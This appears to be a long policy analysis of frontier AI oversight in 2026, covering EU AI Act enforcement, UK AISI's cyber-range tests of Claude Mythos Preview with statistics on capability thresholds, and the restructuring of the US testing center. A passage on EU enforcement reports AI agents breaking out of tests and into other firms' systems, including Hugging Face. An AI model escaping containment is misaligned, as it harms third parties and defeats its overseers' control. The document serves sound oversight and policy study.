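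Under the safety chapter, each company defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company also explains which risks it will accept, allows a safety margin, and sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. These tiers are true capability thresholds. The company still sets them and does much of the measuring, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but its reasoning now goes to a regulator that can act on it.

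The Code provides for independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own tests, and the AI Office is working out who qualifies. At a workshop in July 2026, the Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls for evaluators free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. This standard is demanding because the developer often pays for the test and always controls access before release.

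If the Office thinks a company has set a tier too high, it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If the dialogue fails, three articles of the Act give the Office stronger tools.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents by a set date. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the Board. It can appoint outside experts to help, and seek access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can call for safeguards if such an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. It can also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Alternatively, the company can offer commitments during talks, and the Commission may make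 them binding.

Article 93 oddly requires an evaluation before safeguards but not before withdrawal, a much harsher measure that need only be "necessary and appropriate". A cautious Commission would surely want an evaluation before withdrawing a major product, if only because the company could take it to court. So in an ordinary dispute over a tier, the Office probably can't substitute its own number without showing that the company has failed in its legal duties or that the model is a serious concern.

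Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

### A dangerous model below the line

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and sells it in Europe. Outside researchers then find that it matches the best models at breaking into computer networks, though it is mediocre at most other things.

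| Step | Who acts | Time limit in law |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission, if the model meets the capability test | The company | Two weeks |
| Request documents for the panel | 20 panel members, then the AI Office | Two weeks for the Office to process it; the Commission sets the company's deadline |
| Adopt a qualified alert | 31 panel members | None |
| Act on the alert or close it | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert |
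| Designate the model | The Commission | None |
| Evaluate the model | The AI Office, after consulting the Board | None; the Commission sets the deadline for access |
| Call for safeguards or withdrawal | The Commission | None |

The company probably won't notify the Commission, because the presumption doesn't apply and it can argue that one outstanding skill does not make its model equal to the most advanced ones. The law has no agreed benchmark that would refute this argument. So someone in the AI Office or on the scientific panel would have to notice the model.

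If the panel adopts an alert, the ground it chooses matters slightly. The natural ground is that the model belongs in the strict category, but the paragraph of Article 52 on designation refers only to alerts about a concrete risk to the Union. A careful panel would cite both. The Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative, so the gap gives a company's lawyers an argument but does little to help the company avoid designation.

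The order of the next two steps, evaluation and designation, is a bigger problem. Under Article 92, the Office can investigate systemic risks only in models that are already in the category, and this one is not. The Office could instead evaluate whether the company broke its duty to notify, if documents alone had not settled the matter. Or the Commission could designate the model first, based on the researchers' results, the panel's evidence and the company's answers, and evaluate it afterwards. Designating first seems more straightforward, since a successful break-in is already firm evidence of the model's ability.

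Once the model is designated, its maker takes on the full duties and must assess and reduce the hacking risk. If the Office's evaluation confirms serious concern, the Commission can call for safeguards or withdrawal. The Office's two fixed periods add up to four weeks if they run one after the other and nobody asks for more information. The other steps have no fixed length, and the model stays on sale throughout unless the Commission intervenes early. If the company has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, a withdrawal would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

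### The first months of enforcement

By late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model below the compute line, and no qualified alert appears to have become public. The Commission has mainly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, four weeks after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, external evaluation and monitoring models after release, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

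The Office had a more urgent subject after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests that summer and into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of July, officials said both companies had told them before the news became public, The Indian Express reported. But in November, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her remarks, including that the Office had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday.

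The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed to the requests, which asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members were still working out the scope of their first projects on 23 November. So far the panel has been more useful in advising an inquiry already under way than in warning of risks.

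The incidents also exposed a dispute about when the law applies. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would take effect if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The duty to notify can arise while a model is still in training, so on the official's reading, the Commission may know that a powerful model is coming and still have to wait for a release or an accident before it enforces the safety rules.

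The Commission has also had difficulty getting access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model. The UK's institute, which cannot compel companies to give it access, had already tested Mythos. A Commission spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access, and officials had yet to decide which EU bodies would use OpenAI's offer. The episode seems to predate August 2026, so it shows only what access the Commission could get without the threat of a fine.

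Legal access will be of limited use without somewhere safe to run the tests. A copy of a model that excels at hacking is worth stealing, and journalists asked the Commission how it would protect one. By September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission did not say which models it would test there.

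## The UK AI Security Institute and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI tested the model before deployment and found that it could take over a simulated company network without human help. The British government already had test results while the European Commission was still talking to Anthropic about access. Neither the institute nor any British regulator had the power to stop a release.

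### An adviser inside a department

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI's access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of the companies that make them, and they think this arrangement is under threat. The institute's authority is limited to testing the models companies lend it, advising ministers and publishing.

The institute's place in government is slightly unclear. Its website, including the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, still puts it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the government appears to have reorganized that department after Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on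 Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses of Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now serves in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He also attends Cabinet.

The institute has also had a shorter route to the Prime Minister. When the UK government published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. One person could therefore pass on a worrying result quickly, but this depends on the same person holding both jobs.

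The institute is well funded for a body of this kind. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, reports that its US counterpart is allocated about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share.

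UK AISI signed a memorandum with its US counterpart early on and began joint testing. It has since announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it agreed to share findings and good practice with the Australian institute. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had already studied more than 30 frontier systems. That experience is probably part of the reason companies keep giving it access to their models.

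*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, describes the institute's role as checking companies' claims, helping them improve their safeguards and keeping the government informed. The institute could use national security information that private evaluators don't have. It considered the science too immature for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe, so it did not include certification in its role.

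In the same document, the institute said it had begun to identify capability thresholds. Its more ambitious goal was to eventually assign a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. This would settle much of what companies and governments have left vague since Seoul. But neither of the institute's 2026 posts on Mythos gives a score at which anyone should act.

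### The tests of April and May

The institute gave Mythos two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, like the hacking tasks in the joint exercises with other institutes. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

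Each of those challenges tests a skill in isolation. A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to gain control of the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.

In April, Mythos became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the institute did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

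Anthropic then gave the institute a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The institute warns that its assessment of frontier capabilities can change without the release of a new model. Under a rule requiring one test per named model, testing would have ended with the April result.

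The institute listed reasons why its ranges are easier than real targets. Its testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked much of the security software that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems once inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

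The institute, however, limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so a patient attacker with more money might get further. The test may therefore overstate the danger to a bank with a good security team and understate what the model can do against a small firm with no security team.

### Ten attempts and a line at one half

Suppose a British rule had required ministers to act when a model completed "The Last Ones" in at least half of its attempts. Read literally, the rule would have applied to the May version of Mythos but not the April version.

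Ten attempts are too few to support either verdict. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for success rates measured over few trials, runs from about 11 to 60 percent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31 to 83 percent for 6 in 10. Both ranges include 50 percent. A model that succeeds half the time on average would succeed three or fewer times in ten attempts about 17 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 30 percent would succeed five or more times about 15 percent of the time.

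The two scores don't clearly show that the May version was better at this range, either. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least as wide as 3 versus 6 successes would appear in more than a third of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test gives 0.37). The "Cooling Tower" results are better evidence of improvement, because the model went from never finishing that range to finishing it three times.

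Evaluators would need about 47 attempts to tell a true success rate of 30 percent from one of 50 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could use 4.7 billion tokens on one model and one range. A government could presumably pay for that if a major decision depended on it, but finding the time before a release may be harder. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for standard testing and several weeks for its most thorough tier.

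The wording of the rule matters more than the number of attempts, as three versions of it show.

| Rule: act if the model completes the range in... | Mythos, April (3 of 10) | Mythos, May (6 of 10) | GPT-5.5 (3 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least half of the attempts made | No action | Act | No action |
| at least half, shown with 95 percent confidence | No action | No action | No action |
| any attempt | Act | Act | Act |

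Under the second rule, a small test can justify doing nothing, so a company that wanted to avoid action would benefit from fewer attempts. Officials could instead require action unless the evaluator shows that the rate is below half. All three models would trigger action under that rule.

The third rule is the easiest to defend if the concern is a determined attacker. With a true success rate of 30 percent, three independent attempts give about a 66 percent chance of at least one success. A 32-step attack is also hard to complete by luck, so a single success is good evidence of ability unless the range itself is faulty. The main objection is that real attackers may not be able to retry freely, because a failed attempt could alert the target's defenders, which the institute's ranges did not have.

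### How quickly a line ages

Even a good rule can become outdated within a year. To measure progress, the institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter hacking tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of tasks AI models could handle was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At that rate, models would handle tasks about 5.9 times as long after a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the November rate.

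If officials had set a threshold at an eight-hour working day of expert effort when Sonnet 4.5 was at 16 minutes, the threshold would have been 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings away. They would have expected models to reach it in a little over three years at the November rate, or just under two at the February rate. But by May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, the newer Mythos was solving all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

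The AI Security Institute says that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trends, and that it doesn't know whether this is a one-time jump or a faster trend. Its figures are also limited because only six tasks are that long, and few of those have been timed with human experts. The February estimate seems fairly stable, since leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which implies yearly growth of roughly 5 to 8 times.

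Like the threshold, the tests become outdated. To keep results comparable over time, the institute limits each of these shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate a task length for them. The limit can also change whether a model meets a threshold. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks with the limit, and all six without it. A threshold that requires solving all six would therefore need to specify a token budget.

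An annual review is too slow at this pace, and legislation is slower. The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry into AI in July 2025 and reported in September 2026. The February trend implies that task length grew about eightfold over those 14 months. Parliament would do better to define the dangerous ability and the duty to act in law, and leave the scores and token budgets to a body that can change them in weeks.

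### From the test to the Prime Minister

Most people learned of the April finding from a post on the institute's website. The post advised organizations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. It also referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, which runs a scheme for basic protection. The institute and the NCSC published a joint post on how defenders could prepare for frontier AI and use it. By the time of the May results, the NCSC had also published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

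So the NCSC did what an advisory agency can do fairly quickly. The institute does not say in its posts whether it gave the NCSC a fuller private report, or when ministers first saw the results. The timing matters a great deal because the best time for ministers to ask Anthropic for changes was before it announced the model.

Narayan responded publicly to the May results in an emailed statement quoted in an article on longform.social. He said that cyber abilities were advancing "much faster than we expected" and were starting to create real risks for organizations with weak defenses, but that the tools could also help security teams fix flaws faster. He announced no new measures in the quoted statement.

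In the House of Commons in May, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough, as recorded by Westminster Brief. The minister replied that existing rules cover AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots within its scope. The reply did not cover what the government would do about an unreleased model that is very good at hacking.

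The Bank of England warned in late November of risks from frontier AI models, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The institute's two posts do not mention financial regulators, so they do not show whether the Bank received the Mythos results directly.

The clearest case of evaluators informing policymakers is the letter that the directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November. His office published the four-page letter the next day at his request. By then the subject had grown from one model's hacking ability to AI systems that help build their successors. The directors wrote, as quoted by The Straits Times, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also said they were highly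 uncertain about where the present course would lead.

On 30 November, more than seven months after the first Mythos result, Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He also used the institute's cyber results to make his case. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his remarks to the doubling times of eight months and then under five, and to the faster progress of the strongest models since.

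The prime minister also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. 10 Downing Street describes him as asking companies to be transparent, which he could not require, and offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

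### Whether to give the institute powers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for an AI law and a single regulator to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Existing British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system. The committee found that regulators can neither test a system before its release nor block its release if they consider the risk unacceptable. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor's *AI & Human Rights* (2026), the proposed regulator could do both and could also withdraw risky systems from the market.

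The committee also wanted to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament a week earlier had made the same request and called for licensing of advanced AI. A member of Parliament has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes as the latest of several private members' bills on AI. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

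The government's reply was due by 14 November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government had replied by the end of the month without committing to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for the institute. It said it would keep the existing framework under review.

There is a serious case for keeping the institute as an adviser without enforcement powers, and the Mythos tests are the best evidence for it. The institute got two versions of the model within weeks, while the Commission, which has a statute but can't enforce it yet, got none. A company may also be franker with a tester that can't punish it. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's November letter drew on internal data from OpenAI and Anthropic, including how much of their research their own models now do. An adviser can also change its tests whenever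 the models improve, without waiting for Parliament.

The institute's testing depends on the companies continuing to cooperate. A lab that expects an embarrassing result could refuse access, or delay it until too close to launch for proper testing, and the institute would have no recourse. The institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs it is supposed to check. There is no evidence that this softened the Mythos reports, which were fairly blunt, but the pressure to soften a finding would be greatest when it threatened a company's revenue.

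According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A system built around pre-deployment tests can miss these models entirely, and developers' goodwill may not be enough to close that gap. The institute plans to draft voluntary standards on monitoring, automated research and risk management. For now, outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to their own limits.

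Some regulators doubted that new powers were their greatest need. In February they told the human rights committee that they lacked money and needed closer cooperation, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, did not think the problems in its field "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. But the committee's inquiry was mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. More staff would help with those problems but would not give anyone the right to examine an unreleased model.

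Ludlam and colleagues raise two practical objections to the committee's plan. A law would take time to write, and a single regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in settings as different as hospitals and law firms. The second objection is weaker for capability thresholds, because a model's ability to break into networks does not depend on which sector uses it, and the government already has a specialist body that can measure that ability.

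The argument about candor is a reason to keep enforcement away from the testers, but a much weaker reason to have no enforcement at all. Parliament could give UK AISI a right of access, including to models that companies use only internally, and give any power to delay a release to a minister or regulator. Companies might then be somewhat more guarded because they would know that the minister or regulator would receive the results, though they already know that the institute briefs the Prime Minister.

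A milder version would copy the rule for American weapons testing. A company would have to wait for the institute's report before releasing a frontier model, but could then release it whatever the findings. This would guarantee the institute access, and ministers and the company's executives would see the findings before the release decision. The institute would need a firm deadline, perhaps four weeks, because otherwise it could block a release by being slow. The rule would also need to cover new checkpoints, or a company could submit one version for testing and release a better one.

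## The US Commerce Department's testing center and its loss of a public voice

UK AISI's American counterpart also tests companies' models by agreement and has no power to stop a release, so its influence depends on who hears its findings. For a time it published findings on at least some models. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

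The testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never given it permanent legal standing, so an administration can rename or redirect it without a vote.

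### From safety institute to industry contact

The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called on leading companies to share safety test results with the government. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been a White House aide, so links to the president's staff are not new. In August 2024, the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

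President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office but left the institute in place. Kelly left in February 2025 (South China Morning Post, *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course*, 2025), and the departure looked like the start of a closure. Later that month Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for" because the administration was reportedly about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

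The institute continued under a new name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers much as before. A year later, the administration restricted the center, citing national security.

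On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones to fit the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies could take part and gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

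Lutnick had made the center the industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI. A day before the announcement, reports emerged that the administration was considering government clearance of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such clearance would make it much more important which officials received the test results.

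### What one public evaluation contained

Four days before the agreements, the center had published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares it with three American models on nine tests. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
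|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
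| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall ability score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The center calculates the overall score with a method that psychologists developed for exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts them on a scale where a 200-point increase in ability roughly triples the odds of success. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

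The center concluded from these scores that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had matched models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 on several well-known public tests but fell well behind on PortBench, whose tasks the center keeps private. The center had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick ones that made a Chinese model look weak. It also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

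The report is less informative about dangerous abilities. The hacking score is most relevant to a capability threshold, but the center estimated it from a subset of the 285 challenges. It used a standard agent program and a budget of 1 million tokens per task. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, though those tasks are longer and the center weights its tokens, so the budgets aren't directly comparable. Even so, a determined attacker would probably get more out of the model than this test did. The center says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets.

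The overall score also gives five fields equal weight, so hacking counts for a fifth of it, the same as mathematics. A model that was superb at breaking into networks but ordinary at everything else would get a modest overall score. Such a model could fall below the EU's compute threshold, and a general ranking would not identify it much more reliably.

A policymaker could still have used the report. If the eight-month lag holds, policymakers can estimate roughly when anyone will be able to download abilities that only American companies sell today, and so how long they have to fix the weaknesses those abilities would expose. A procurement official could learn that, on tasks both models solved, DeepSeek's model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

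The center stated no capability threshold, so its evaluation could not show whether the model had crossed one. The evaluation also did not test whether the model could help with biological weapons, because its science questions measured general knowledge. The model had already been released, so the results could not have delayed its release.

### A year of departures and instructions

The center's troubles in 2026 began in April, when its new director, Collin Burns, left after four days. Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. The White House asked him to resign because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in an open dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen limits on autonomous weapons.

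Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. A senior Commerce official later said that at about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If that account is right, the White House was helping to run the center before the spring agreements and well before anyone reported it.

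The instruction to stop publishing became public on Tuesday, 9 June. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cited people familiar with the matter who said that Cairncross and others had told the center to halt its public assessments while the administration carried out an executive order from the week before. That order made the National Security Agency responsible for setting a classified threshold. White House officials had also told the center to take down its May announcement while they finished the order. A national security memo published that same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the center.

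The Journal described a struggle over jurisdiction as well as secrecy. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation, and the order was a win for them. Other officials were upset because they thought it assigned a new group work that the center was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* likewise called it a fight over who reviews the strongest models and how much the public sees. Bessent had no direct responsibility for AI testing, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to him. Amazon evidently considered him a more useful contact than the official one.

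The center nevertheless published twice in July. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu. NIST (2026) reported that the model seemed harder to jailbreak (bypass its safeguards with prompts) than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run their own copy can get around the safeguards anyway. The full document (NIST, 2026) also covers Z.ai's revenue and stock market value.

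The other July report, written jointly with UK AISI, assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published on 23 July, so defenders had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

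The institutes ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, in one of ten attempts. Under a rule that required action after any success, that one completion was enough to put Kimi K3 over the threshold, and anyone would soon be able to download it.

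These reports seem inconsistent with a complete ban. The June instruction may have been temporary, or the administration may have made an exception for Chinese models. Reports that Chinese models trail American ones suit an administration that wants to lead, and they don't embarrass an American company. The Kimi K3 comparison gives the American results as a group average, so readers can't see how any one company's model did.

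Fall resigned on 20 July, three days before the joint report. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, a Reuters story. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

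In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The center took its new name after Trump's order of 29 September, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order does not change statutes or impose duties on companies, so the center gained no new work with its new name.

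On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the story, including the White House's explanation that coordination problems with Commerce showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

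ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, described a looser arrangement. Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change, but an informal request is easier to deny than a transfer and harder for Congress to examine. No later change in the center's position appears to have become public by the end of November.

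### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a second body on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names the other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
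- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relies on press reports for its description of the charter. The group has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

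At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter. The conservative site RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton said the meeting had set a path for carrying out the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations among its contents.

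The published descriptions do not place the center under the Force or give the Force any say over its tests. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. The center's senior people would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and neither of them leads the Force. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority Clayton would have or whether he would review the most advanced models. An official who wants to know whether a model is dangerous can therefore ask at least three bodies (the center, the Force and the National Security Agency), and it isn't clear that any of them must tell the others what it finds.

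The Accord makes the center's role even less certain. If companies audit themselves and hire outside evaluators, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" asked Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reproduces the longer version of the AP story, which includes his question. A company can limit a private evaluator's access or drop it altogether, and it can do much the same to the center, which also tests by agreement. But the center can add knowledge of threats that private firms aren't allowed to see.

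### Whether security officials should control the tests

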